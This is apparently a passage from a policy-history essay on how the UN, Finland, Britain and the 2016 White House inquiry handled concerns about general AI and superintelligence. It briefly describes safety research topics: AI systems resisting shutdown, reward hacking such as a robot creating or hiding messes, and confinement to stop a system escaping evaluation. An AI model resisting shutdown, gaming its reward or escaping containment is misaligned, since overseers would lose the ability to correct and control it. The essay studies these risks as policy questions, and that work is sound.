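UNICRI's work on AI led to a permanent office. Smith told the General Assembly on 29 September 2016 that UNICRI was opening the first centre on AI and robotics in the UN system. On 7 September 2017, she and a Dutch ambassador signed the agreement to host it in The Hague (UNICRI 2017). The Dutch government and the city supported the centre, and UNICRI celebrated its formal launch on 10 July 2019 (UNICRI 2019).

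UNICRI's AI programme began in 2014 or early 2015 (its own pages give different dates), before Bostrom and Tegmark's briefing at the New York meeting, so they deserve little of the credit for it. UNICRI lists the meeting among the centre's notable past activities, so the briefing probably helped to publicise the existing programme.

The centre is a standing institution, but its work ranks lower on the ladder of responses, alongside exchanging information. UNICRI's *Centre on Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* lists training, expert meetings, a risk assessment and workshops for policymakers. The centre has no role in inspecting laboratories or setting rules for them. Its stated focus is crime and security. The problems it names include biased algorithms, invasions of privacy, the autonomous use of force, criminal misuse, and job losses that might lead to migration and crime, but not general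 AI. A later profile, GFCE's *The United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI)*, describes a toolkit that the centre produced with INTERPOL to help police forces use AI responsibly. This work was useful but had little to do with what Bostrom had gone to New York to discuss. Other parts of the UN were by then holding their own talks on autonomous weapons.

### Finland's search for priorities

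Finland's foreign ministry took existential risk more seriously than any other government department in these cases. It paid the Global Priorities Project, a collaboration between Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism, to develop policy priorities for the international community.

The work began with a workshop in Oxford on 8 and 9 February 2016. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that twenty academics and policymakers from Britain, the United States, Germany, Finland and Sweden attended, including diplomats. They were looking for concrete objectives that somebody could achieve in five to ten years, and they came up with more than 140. They then ranked the ideas in two sessions, one on impact and the other on how easy it would be to make progress. Three came out on top:

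- a series of side events on existential risk at conferences such as Davos or the Munich Security Conference
- a $1 million prize for alternative food supplies
- international planning for engineered pandemics

The participants tended to prefer measures that build the world's capacity to deal with existential risk, such as more research, over measures that reduce a risk directly. The institute admitted that this might reflect who attended.

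The researchers also travelled to Helsinki, where they had more access to government than most people who worried about superintelligence. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, they held a full-day workshop with Finnish government agencies, followed by meetings at the Office of the President and with groups working on policy planning and arms control.

The final report, published in 2017, recommended developing rules for research on solar geoengineering (cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight into space), planning and rehearsing internationally for severe engineered pandemics, and building international attention to existential risk in general. None of these recommendations is specific to AI, although the report describes superintelligence as a possible existential risk.

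The passage on AI is short and suggests nothing a government might do. It cites a 2014 survey in which the median expert gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2040, and a 75 percent chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years. The Global Priorities Project warned that the sample was small and possibly biased, but thought the answers justified taking the possibility seriously. It described two dangers. Superintelligence might make other risks worse, by upsetting the political balance between states or helping people create dangerous technologies. It might also be so powerful and opaque that nobody could ensure it behaved well.

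The appendix on method partly explains why. The team started with 107 ideas, oddly fewer than the Oxford workshop alone had counted. It removed duplicates and ideas that were too vague, that only one particular actor could pursue, or that mattered mostly to a single research community. Team members then scored the rest on difficulty, value, and the money and effort already going into them. They kept the 15 highest-scoring ideas and added two from categories that would otherwise have been left out. After further study, they cut the 17 to six and then to three.

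The appendix lists ideas from the second stage onwards, and none is specifically about AI. The report does not include the full set of 107, so readers cannot tell whether the team rejected proposals on AI or never received any. The rule about research communities could easily have removed some. The report describes AI safety as a set of difficult and only recently recognised technical problems, which made it look like a job for computer scientists. For a similar reason, the team later rejected a proposal to require insurance for risky pathogen research, which it considered a topic for synthetic biologists.

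Two broader proposals that would have covered AI among other risks were also dropped. A large increase in funding for research on existential risk reached the final six ideas, but the team dropped it after feedback from a workshop. A forecasting body, which might have monitored progress towards general AI, was cut when 17 ideas remained, because the team thought an organisation working on existential risk could decide for itself how much forecasting to do. Monitoring and funding research are two of the least demanding responses a government could make, yet the team listed both among the report's discarded interventions. It added that it had not studied any of them enough to say whether they were good or bad ideas.

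Engineered pandemics and solar geoengineering each received a recommendation and superintelligence did not, although the Global Priorities Project said all three were so unprecedented that few existing instruments could deal with them. The newness of AI therefore cannot fully explain the omission. The difference was probably that diplomats had existing work to build on for the other two. On pandemics, they had the World Health Organization, the Biological Weapons Convention and a tradition of emergency exercises. On geoengineering, researchers had already written a set of principles and a draft code of conduct. Nothing comparable existed for general AI while the team was making its choices. Even the Asilomar principles date only from January 2017.

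That left the third recommendation, on attention, as the only one that could help with AI. The options under it included a General Assembly resolution, training courses for officials and a commissioner for future generations. The Global Priorities Project thought that governments could carry out all of these without any tangible result, and that a resolution would probably not change what most states already planned to do. It also expected progress to be slow. Experts had recognised climate change as a serious risk in the 1950s, but states did not set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change until 1988. Shared disasters had often prompted international action, but with an existential risk, action that waited for a disaster might come too late.

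AI was even less visible in the public announcement of the report. The University of Oxford's *World leaders warned of existential risks in new report*, which announced the launch at the Finnish Embassy in London, named pandemics, extreme climate change and nuclear war as three of the most pressing risks, but did not mention that the report discussed AI.

### A chapter for the British government's chief scientist

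The British case was the first of the three and the only one in which officials replied to the researchers in print. In November 2014 Sir Mark Walport, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, published his first annual report, on innovation and risk, in two volumes. One contained evidence from outside experts, with a notice that their views were not government policy. Walport and Claire Craig, the director of the Government Office for Science, responded in the other.

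*Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014), a chapter in the evidence volume, based its case for taking AI seriously on a disagreement among experts. In 2012 Vincent Müller and Bostrom had asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Only 29 replied. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance by 2050, and an 8 percent chance that the consequences would be extremely bad, on the scale of an existential catastrophe. Beckstead and Ord cautioned against taking these figures at face value, partly because so few researchers had replied and partly because experts at building AI are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects on society.

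By contrast, a panel of about 20 leading researchers, convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2009, was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of machines on a large scale. It wanted to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were. Beckstead and Ord complained that the panel had not explained its reasons and that nobody who was worried had been there to argue. They concluded that they could not rule out a genuine risk, and that the government should therefore support further research and include long-term AI risks in its horizon scanning, the routine search for developments that may matter later.

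This was a modest request, and their evidence was good enough to support it. A survey with 29 replies can show that some experts are worried, though not that they are right. But the request was much narrower than the problem they described. They wrote that AI might give a single country a decisive strategic advantage, that even a large country had reasons to spend too little on existential risks, and that one country's refusal to cooperate could cause severe problems. They did not ask Britain to raise any of this with other governments. That September, Beckstead and colleagues had called for research, monitoring and guidance "on a global level" in a brief, *Unprecedented technological risks* (2014). The chapter uses almost the same words to begin a sentence that calls only for better understanding and for institutions that are fit for purpose.

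Walport and Craig (2014), in *Innovation*, accepted the need to scan the horizon constantly, but warned readers to "be careful of the 'Pandora's box' argument", the claim that a new technology might have unforeseen consequences that threaten the human race. People had opened that box, they wrote, when they discovered fire. This does not really answer Beckstead and Ord's chapter. Beckstead and Ord had agreed that technology had so far done far more good than harm, but they argued that people have learned to manage most technologies by trial and error, which is no use if the first serious error is fatal. The Royal Society of Biology's *Innovation and GM* (2014) quoted the warning in a short news item about the report.

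Walport and Craig also wanted people to discuss particular uses of a technology instead of asking whether the whole technology was good or bad. With nanotechnology, for example, the right question was whether a specific particle in a household product was safe to breathe. This is sensible advice for existing products, but it is hard to apply to general AI, which would not have just one use.

Walport and Craig's rule for international decisions suited AI better. They proposed that a decision should have an international dimension whenever one country's use of an innovation creates risks for another. In a case study printed with the chapter by Beckstead and Ord, Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge had written that AI was unlikely to stay within a single nation. General AI would therefore have met the test, but Walport and Craig gave geoengineering as their clear example. Price and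 Ó hÉigeartaigh had pointed out that countries could choose not to use geoengineering, whereas commercial incentives would push some other dangerous technologies forward whatever governments decided.

Four sections of the official volume end with calls for action. Walport and Craig asked the government to develop its register of national risks, universities to train more specialists in risk, and regulators to answer for what they prevented as well as what they allowed. They asked European institutions to take more independent scientific advice. They had agreed with Beckstead and Ord that somebody should be doing horizon scanning, but they left it out of these calls, so they did not ask any department to watch for general AI.

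## The evidence the White House gathered in 2016

In May 2016 the White House chartered the Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, under the National Science and Technology Council, to monitor the progress of AI. Walport and Craig had stopped short of requesting such a body in Britain. The White House also planned a series of public workshops and, in June, invited written comments from the public. People who worried about general AI could now tell officials directly what they wanted the government to do.

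### The officials in charge

Ed Felten, a Princeton professor of computer science and public affairs, led the work. He was deputy US chief technology officer for a year and a half, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly, and co-chaired the subcommittee with Michael Garris, a senior scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Terah Lyons, a White House policy adviser, was its executive secretary. Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, and John Holdren, who chaired the Council and directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), were senior to them.

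Twenty departments and agencies joined the subcommittee, along with seven offices that served the president directly. Its members included the Social Security Administration, the State Department, the Defense Department, the CIA, the National Security Agency, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Council.

According to the National Science and Technology Council, the members were to follow the state of the art in government, in companies and abroad, and to watch for "important technology milestones". They were also to share good practice in using AI and advise on federal research priorities. The first two tasks are forms of monitoring, the lowest rung of the ladder of responses. They came close to milestone monitoring, but nobody had settled which achievements would count as milestones. The State Department's membership gave diplomats a way to follow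 the subject, but the tasks did not include talking to other governments.

In *The White House Considers the Future of AI*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2016) called the federal system "woefully unprepared" for AI and presented the subcommittee as a response. The institute is concerned with existential risk, but Conn introduced the inquiry to its readers through forthcoming uses of narrow AI: self-driving cars, automated diagnosis and software that predicts crime.

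### Five workshops

OSTP first announced four workshops and later added one at Stanford University. More than 2,000 people attended in person.

| Date (2016) | Place | Subject | OSTP's co-hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | Law and governance | National Economic Council, University of Washington |
| 7 June | Washington, DC | AI for social good | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Computing Community Consortium |
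| 23 June | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and benefits to society | Stanford University |
| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
| 7 July | New York | Social and economic impacts | National Economic Council, New York University |

When Felten announced the workshop series, Fortune (2016) cited job losses and autonomous weapons as examples of AI's risks. The workshops mostly dealt with technology that already existed or was close to ready. In Washington, the themes were cities, the environment, health and public welfare. The Computing Community Consortium (2016) reported that one of the two keynote speakers there, Lynn Overmann of OSTP, talked about criminal justice. Other speakers described using AI to track whales and turtles.

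The New York workshop's original title limited it to the effects of AI "in the Near-Term", according to Inside Privacy's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Workshops and Working Group* (2016). Fast Forward Labs' *What We Liked at AINow* (2016), written by attendees, listed among its highlights a White House official's admission that the government had a long way to go in improving how it collected data. None of the five workshops was about relations between countries.

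### Safety and control in Pittsburgh

The organisers of the Pittsburgh workshop were mostly thinking of near-term problems, although its title was the one most likely to attract people who worried about superintelligence. They wanted to know how engineers could show that a system would behave safely outside the laboratory. Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of a self-driving car passing through roadworks on a rainy night. The problem gets harder if the car's software changes as it learns, and harder again if it has to deal with other systems that are also learning.

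William Scherlis, the organiser, saw "a window of opportunity" to make safety part of ordinary engineering while the industry was young. Spice (2016) reported in *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control* that he hoped to do this without giving up much of what the systems could do. Like Brundage, Scherlis did not think safety always had to come at the expense of performance, and he also wanted to make AI engineers more productive.

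Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) names the seventeen experts who spoke after the introductions. Four worked for the government: John Launchbury of DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency; Jason Matheny of its counterpart for the intelligence agencies; Andy Grotto of the National Security Council; and Reid Simmons of the National Science Foundation. The others came from universities and from companies including Google, Microsoft and Uber. None represented an organisation devoted to existential risk.

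Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, one such organisation, spoke the day before at a technical workshop that the university ran separately. Dario Amodei of Google Brain, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on practical safety research, spoke there too. So did Felten, who led the inquiry, which gave the institute access to him even though it had no place on the public programme.

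During the workshops and related meetings, officials asked researchers how the government could recognise milestones in AI, especially any that suggested general AI was approaching. The Council sorted the answers into three types, which MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* quotes. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit group that works on the safety of general AI.)

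- **Broader tasks.** Some researchers expected narrow systems to become general by gradually taking on wider and less structured work. A milestone would be a robot as good as a person at the full range of routine housecleaning.
- **Fewer methods.** Others pointed out that AI relied on separate methods for different problems, and expected researchers to unify them. A milestone would be a single method that could do what had previously required several.
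- **Specific technical problems.** Others thought progress depended on solving particular challenges. They most often mentioned transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned to a range of new uses.

The subcommittee could use these answers to decide where to look, but they were not an agreed list, because each assumed a different route to general AI. The cleaning robot would also have been a poor warning sign, because it needs dexterity as well as intelligence, so software could become very capable long before anyone built one.

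### The request for written comments

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* on 27 June 2016 and accepted replies of up to 2,000 words until 22 July. The request lists eleven topics. The third is safety and control, and four others are about research questions or scientific training. None mentions other countries. This made it easier to ask for research than for diplomacy, because a treaty could only be suggested under a general heading such as governance, or under the last topic, which invited anything OSTP had left out.

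On 6 September Felten and Lyons (2016) released all 161 responses. They appear in one numbered file, the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The first 49 give some idea of what individuals sent in. Twelve of these discuss machines that match or surpass people, or that become self-aware and pursue their own ends (numbers 9, 14, 16, 19, 21, 22, 27, 32, 42, 44, 46 and 49). Another four raise the rights or standing of artificial minds (18, 34, 35 and 41), and including them brings the total to 16. Neither figure includes jokes or passing references to films.

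These counts are rough, and the proportion may not hold for all 161. The 49 entries came from 45 respondents, because one person sent the same comment twice and two others sent several. Nearly all wrote as individuals, and the best-known organisations working on general AI come later in the file. The responses also varied in quality. One reads, in full, "Use Clarke's three laws!", presumably meaning Isaac Asimov's.

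None of the 49 respondents asked for a treaty. A respondent at the Hinckley Institute of Politics came closest, reporting someone else's view that "global policy" should prevent the release of reckless autonomous programs. He himself suggested that universities draft standards. Others saw foreign countries as competitors. The head of an Arizona company called for a classified "Manhattan Project" on AI and warned that the United States would have to follow China and India unless it took the lead. A Harvard radiologist wanted policymakers to help American companies dominate medical AI.

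The 12 who discussed general AI disagreed widely about its danger. One thought nobody could control a superintelligence, while another looked forward to following its advice. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, dismissed the idea of machines running amok but worried that whole industries' profits would go to a single company or person. Patrick Winston and Gerald Sussman of MIT wanted to ban the use of any autonomous agent that could affect people's welfare unless it could explain its decisions in a form that others could challenge.

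Five of the 12 asked for research funding or complained that there was too little. Others wanted changes that the United States could make by itself, such as a basic income or new rules on legal liability. None suggested that the country approach another government.

One of the five was Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, co-author of the Benevolent AGI Treaty proposal. He told OSTP that about 10,000 scientists were working on AI and only about 100 were fully engaged in making it safe. He thought the most dangerous systems would be those deliberately made malevolent, and he listed armies and governments among those who might try to make them. This was a strong reason for states to seek an agreement, but his response did not propose one.

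### What the organisations asked for

MIRI published excerpts from 14 of the later responses, choosing passages on safety and the long-term future of AI. The excerpts show what several leading organisations on both sides thought, but not how common any opinion was.

Bostrom replied for the Future of Humanity Institute. He recommended four research topics that he called "shovel ready", meaning that researchers could start on them at once:

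- **Scalable oversight:** making sure a system behaves as intended when people can give it little or no feedback.
- **Interruptibility:** removing a system's incentive to resist being switched off, which it might otherwise have if stopping would cost it future reward.
- **Reward hacking:** preventing a system from meeting the letter of its objective in a harmful way, for example by causing problems so that it can earn rewards for solving them.
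- **Value learning:** working out what people want without their having to say so, even though people are not perfectly rational.

Some AI safety research would be useful well before general AI. Google and X, a research company formerly called Google X, endorsed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose topics include scalable oversight and reward hacking. X's example of reward hacking was a cleaning robot that covers up a mess instead of removing it. The government could therefore support some of this research without deciding whether Bostrom was right about superintelligence.

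Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wrote that systems would eventually have to learn what their users wanted, and that public funding could help researchers work on this early "rather than trying to react to serious problems after they occur". The Future of Life Institute also asked for more funding, arguing that profits from AI were paying for further development, while safety, ethics and policy could be underfunded because they lay outside the interests of companies and many academic groups.

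MIRI sent two responses. Andrew Critch argued that machine learning researchers were used to building something and seeing what happened, which would be a dangerous way to develop a superintelligent machine. He wanted them trained to search for ways a system might fail, as is common in computer security. He also thought researchers should start on a theory that would let them reason about such a machine before switching it on.

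Concern also came from outside the organisations that specialised in the subject. Manuel Beltran of the aircraft manufacturer Boeing wrote that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences" and called for long-term work on its ethics. He also feared that rich and powerful people might extend their influence by running copies of their own brains on computers. Huw Price of Cambridge quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, who had jokingly valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times the economist John Maynard Keynes, but added that "the sign is uncertain" because the machine might do enormous harm instead.

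### The doubters

Stephen Smith, replying for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom described it. He attributed the alarm partly to people outside the field and partly to successes such as AlphaGo, which had given a false impression of general ability. He did not want false fears to hold back research.

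A survey in the Council's report, however, found that 80 percent of the AI researchers who replied thought human-level general AI would eventually arrive. Researchers could believe this and still doubt Bostrom's account of the danger.

Smith had doubts about superintelligence but still called safety research urgent. He proposed creating and funding a new discipline of AI safety engineering, and suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings. He gave the example of high-speed financial trading, where firms were already in an "arms race" to make faster decisions.

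Sven Koenig, writing for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), thought superintelligence was decades away and might never come. He blamed the media for giving space to "celebrity non-experts". He argued that exaggerated belief in AI could do harm by encouraging careless use and by provoking a backlash against research when AI disappointed people.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, claimed that fears of rogue AI depended on the idea that machines could become sentient. In MIRI's second response, Nate Soares rejected this account because the worry was about badly specified goals, not consciousness. The Chamber's objection applies to some of the public's comments, including one that invoked the film *Terminator*, but not to the argument researchers were making.

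Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that nobody had been able to quantify the risk of a runaway AI, so officials should not use language that made it sound established. This is a good reason for careful wording, though a risk that nobody can measure is not necessarily small. Hagemann also thought private companies and leading technology entrepreneurs were ahead of others in thinking about general AI, and gave OpenAI as an example. In its own response, OpenAI suggested that public money would help.

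### Research money or diplomacy

Many people who disagreed about superintelligence agreed that the government should avoid heavy regulation. The National Science and Technology Council described a general consensus among commenters that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable "at this time". MIRI, one of the organisations most worried about general AI, also advised against broad regulation, because experts were very uncertain about the future and AI could do a lot of good. A few commenters wanted stronger legal measures. One member of the public wanted criminal penalties for letting AI control household devices without proper regulation, and another wanted the law to put AI technology in the public domain.

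People who worried about general AI asked for research much more than diplomacy. Of MIRI's 14 excerpts, only the one from Soares mentions cooperation across borders. He recommended that, in the long term, policymakers give AI designers incentives to work together, "perhaps through multinational and multicorporate collaborations", to discourage race dynamics. For the present, he wanted policymakers to focus on encouraging technical research.

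MIRI left out much of the surrounding text, so some of the other 13 may have asked for more than their excerpts show. Soares's recommendation was far from a proposal that diplomats could have taken up. He did not say which countries should take part or what they should offer each other, and he described collaboration between developers, with governments only encouraging it.

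## What the White House concluded about general AI and international engagement

On 12 October 2016, three months after the last workshop, the National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Felten's subcommittee wrote the report, and the Council's Committee on Technology reviewed and agreed with it. Most of its 23 recommendations concern narrow AI that already existed or was close to ready, such as drones, self-driving cars and software that informs decisions about individuals. None mentions general AI or superintelligence by name. The Council discussed both elsewhere in the report and explained why it thought they should make little difference to what the government did next.

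### The forecast

John Holdren and Megan Smith, who signed the covering letter, thought it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence within 20 years, that is, by October 2036. In the main text, the Council said only that this would not happen for "at least decades", which it presented as the consensus of private-sector experts.

The National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), released with the report, was more careful. It found "no general consensus", although it suggested that most AI researchers believed general AI was still decades away.

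This weaker claim fits the Council's evidence better. The earliest expert estimate the Council cited was 2030, well within Holdren and Smith's 20 years. The Council also cited a survey by Müller and Bostrom, in which half the respondents thought general AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040. Someone who believed that could call general AI very unlikely by 2036 only if they put most of the probability in the four years before 2040. Beckstead and Ord had reported the answers of 29 highly cited researchers, whose median of 2050 was closer to the Council's view. The Council warned that such predictions were highly uncertain.

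One review of 50 years of technology forecasts had found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss. Another, by Armstrong and two colleagues, had found that most of 95 AI predictions made between 1950 and 2012 put general AI about 20 years away. The Council used this history mainly to warn against optimism. But if long-range forecasts are this unreliable, a confident prediction that general AI will arrive late also deserves some doubt.

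### The argument for the same policies either way

The Council fairly outlined the idea of an intelligence explosion. It added that such an explosion was far from certain to be possible, and that machine intelligence might instead keep growing gradually even after surpassing human intelligence. It was less fair about who was worried, associating the fear with science fiction and "some influential industry leaders", and the hope of safe, helpful machines with "many researchers". Stuart Russell, an AI researcher whose textbook the Council used to explain what AI is, had co-written the 2014 article in The Independent warning about superintelligence.

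The Council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". In the near to medium term, it argued, the right policies were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. The argument rests on four claims:

1. General AI is decades away.
2. The best way to prepare for extreme risks is to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already causes.
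3. The government should also invest in research on AI's long-term capabilities and how to manage them.
4. Any measure that would be useful only against superintelligence can wait until there are signs that superintelligence is coming.

The Council stated the first three but not the fourth. Its conclusion still depends on the fourth, because the right policies would no longer be the same if some special measure had to start at once.

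The argument appealed to officials because people on both sides of the dispute over superintelligence had just asked them for safety research.

There was also good evidence that work on present problems would help later. The Council quoted at length from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a house-cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, or hide from people so they cannot tell it about new messes. It might also put a wet mop in an electrical socket to see what happens, or use habits it learned in a factory that are dangerous in an office. Some of these failures come from a goal that omits something people care about, and others from putting a system in situations its designers did not prepare it for. Both problems could also arise in a far more capable machine.

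Other methods would be less useful against superintelligence. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, told the Pittsburgh workshop that extensive testing was the best protection against unintended results because AI algorithms were so opaque. Developers should list the bad outcomes they can foresee, then create specialised tests to rule them out. As an example of what could go wrong without such tests, the Council cited a photo-captioning program that performed well on a high percentage of photos but labelled some pictures of dark-skinned people "gorilla". Developers can add a new test after a failure like that, but they may not get the chance with a machine that is better than they are at finding unexpected ways to reach its goal.

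The claim that working on current AI risks prepares a government for those of advanced AI is weakest on international matters. The United States could do much to improve the security, privacy and safety of its own AI systems without consulting other countries. But making a bail program fairer, for example, would not teach American officials how to check whether another country was keeping a promise about advanced AI.

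### Long-term safety in the research plan

The long-term research that the argument called for belonged naturally in the companion plan. Felten's subcommittee had ordered the plan in June 2016, and a task force led by Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, head of the intelligence agencies' research arm, set out seven strategies for federally funded research.

One strategy was to make AI safe and secure. The National Science and Technology Council listed "goal misspecification" among the main difficulties: people find it hard to translate what they want into computer instructions, so the goal they program may differ from the one they intended. Bostrom's central worry thus appeared in a government document as an engineering problem, alongside more familiar ones such as unpredictable surroundings.

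The strategy ends with a short paragraph on long-term safety. It raises the possibility of "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system makes substantial changes to its own software, and calls for four kinds of research:

- **Self-monitoring:** designs that check whether a system is still behaving consistently with its designers' original goals.
- **Confinement:** ways to stop a system from getting out while people are evaluating it.
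- **Value learning:** one of the four topics that Bostrom had proposed to the White House.
- **Stable values:** values that provably survive the changes a system makes to itself.

This paragraph came closer than the main report to what Bostrom and MIRI had requested. MIRI called even the main report "very promising" and noted its support for research on long-term capabilities.

However, the plan did not require anyone to do this work. Agencies could choose priorities that suited their missions and budgets, and the task force said it was not setting policy on AI research or use.

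The plan also encouraged research towards general AI, which the task force expected to take a long, sustained effort. Bostrom had recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but the plan supported both kinds of research without setting an order of priority. The main report also left the order unclear. Recommendation 13 called for the government to prioritize basic and long-term AI research but did not mention safety, so an agency could have followed it by making AI more capable and doing nothing to make it safer. Recommendation 19 called for progress in AI safety engineering, but it was addressed to AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies.

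### When it is safe to wait

The unstated claim that special measures can wait is the easiest part of the argument to challenge. A government can safely postpone a measure only if it will recognise when to start work, early enough to finish before the measure is needed. If negotiating a treaty and a way to verify it takes 15 years, five years' warning is too little, even if general AI is 40 years away.

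A rough calculation makes the disagreement clearer. Starting early is worthwhile if

p × q × u × L > C

where p is the probability that the fears are justified, q is the probability that the warning would then come too late, and u is the probability that a measure started now would work. L is the loss it would prevent, and C is the extra cost of starting now instead of waiting, including any harm the measure does in the meantime.

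As an illustration, if p is 10 percent, q is 50 percent and u is 20 percent, an early start has a 1 percent chance of preventing the loss, so it is worthwhile if the loss is more than 100 times the cost. To say that the right policies are almost the same either way, the Council had to assume that q is close to zero or that no early measure would be worth its cost.

The Council's own account of diplomacy gave reason to doubt that q was so low. Countries had been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, but the Council reported that they still had "no common understanding" of what such weapons were, even though the weapons were much closer to existing technology than general AI was. The slow international response to climate change, which the Global Priorities Project later pointed out, was another reason for doubt.

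A good argument against early rules is that they may be wrong or harmful. The researchers who advised the White House disagreed about what route would lead to general AI, so a treaty drafted in 2016 might have regulated the wrong thing. It might have dealt mainly with systems like AlphaGo, which learned partly by playing against itself, and left out the language models that later became the most prominent form of AI. Once many countries had ratified a mistaken treaty, correcting it would be slow. The Council was also concerned that regulation could delay useful products.

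This is a strong objection to early regulation, such as binding limits on research, but a much weaker reason to leave general AI out of diplomacy. To prepare, officials could have paid for studies of how to verify an agreement, got to know their counterparts in other countries, or discussed what each government would do if general AI seemed near. These steps would have cost little and left governments free to change their minds, and the Council could have recommended them while still believing that general AI was decades away.

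### Milestones as a warning system

Waiting is safer if somebody is watching for signs of change, and the Council made three recommendations about this:

- **Recommendation 10:** the subcommittee should monitor AI, report regularly to senior officials, particularly on milestones, and update the list of milestones as experts' views changed. It should also consider reporting to the public.
- **Recommendation 11:** the government should monitor AI in other countries, again with particular attention to milestones.
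- **Recommendation 12:** companies should keep the government informed of their general progress, including whether they were likely to reach a milestone soon.

The Council also described ways to forecast progress. Researchers could survey experts repeatedly to see how their opinions changed, or run prediction markets, which give people a financial incentive to forecast accurately. They could also look for trends in patents and scientific papers.

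These were sensible ideas, and milestone monitoring was the closest the Council came to a policy on general AI. But a warning system needs an agreed signal, and the Council had only the three types of milestone that researchers had suggested: success at broader tasks, a single method that replaced several, and solutions to specific technical problems. Monitoring also relied on developers to be open. The Council noted that commercial laboratories regularly published their findings, but warned that competition might make them more secretive. Recommendation 12 gave the government no power to demand information if that happened.

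The Council also did not recommend any action for when a milestone was reached. Senior officials would receive a report and then have to begin deciding what to do. The Council explained in the executive summary that monitoring the rest of the world would give "early warning of important changes arising elsewhere" in case American policy had to change. It did not suggest sharing the warning with other governments or agreeing on a joint response.

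By 2026, AI had gone a long way towards some of these milestones. The Council had illustrated transfer learning with an imagined model that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. In 2026, a single language model could do all of this, and could also write software and solve difficult mathematical problems. Such models had also replaced many of the separate methods that researchers once used for different language tasks. However, robots still could not match a person at the full range of routine cleaning.

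Experts still disagreed about when general AI would arrive. Some expected it within a few years, others not for decades, and some doubted that language models would ever lead to it. They also disagreed about whether the best existing systems already counted as general AI. Only half of the 20 years in Holdren and Smith's forecast had passed, so it was too early to say whether they had been right.

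This weakens the case for waiting for a signal. A government that had fully followed the Council's advice would have seen several milestones pass and still not known how much time was left. Milestones were useful evidence of progress, but they were not enough to determine when a government should begin preparing.

### Obama's interview with *Wired*

President Obama discussed the same questions in an interview with Scott Dadich, the editor of *Wired*, and Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab. According to Slice of MIT's *Media Lab Director Joi Ito on Obama and AI*, they spoke at the White House in August 2016. MIT News noted that the interview appeared online on 12 October, the same day as the Council's report, in an issue that Obama had guest-edited.

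Dadich asked Obama about the fear, which Dadich associated with Musk and Bostrom, that AI would outpace people's ability to understand it. In the exchange that the Future of Humanity Institute reprinted, Obama first discussed specialised AI. He said an algorithm built to maximise profits on the New York Stock Exchange might bring down the market, and one told to penetrate nuclear codes and launch missiles would be dangerous if it was effective and taught itself. His message to his national security team was "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". He said they should worry about hostile people using AI to break into systems, a problem he considered similar to existing cybersecurity work.

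UNICRI had treated AI in much the same way after Bostrom's talk in New York, and Obama's answer also did not deal with a system whose own goal was badly specified.

Obama also thought it prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence "developing on the horizon", as MIRI quoted him. He suggested that general intelligence might take three decades or five, or might never happen, and that future generations would "be able to see it coming and figure it out". He assumed that people would have a warning and time to respond, a claim the Council had left unstated.

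Ito mentioned that a few people thought general AI was quite likely within ten years. He believed it would take "a dozen or two different breakthroughs", so people could track progress by watching for them. Obama joked that somebody would need to be close to the power cord and pull it out when they saw general AI about to happen. His joke illustrates what waiting requires. Somebody must recognise the danger in time and have access to the machine, and the machine must not have found a way to stop them from switching it off. Bostrom's submission to the White House had listed a system's incentive to resist being switched off as a problem that researchers still had to solve.

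When Dadich asked about a new arms race, Obama said international norms, protocols and ways of verifying compliance were in their "infancy", for cybersecurity generally and AI in particular. He thought attack and defence were hard to tell apart, and that public mistrust of government made the problem harder. Because other countries regarded the United States as the leading cyber power, he thought this was the time to offer mutual restraint: "We're willing to restrain ourselves if you are willing to restrain yourselves." He named Russia, China and Iran as sophisticated states that did not always share American values, but said the subject had to become an international issue.

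This was mutual restraint in Barrett's sense. Obama was talking mainly about cybersecurity and did not propose an agreement on general AI, but he named two things such an agreement would need: restraint by rivals and a way to verify it. He also thought work on verification had barely begun, which was a reason to start early.

### What the Council recommended on international engagement

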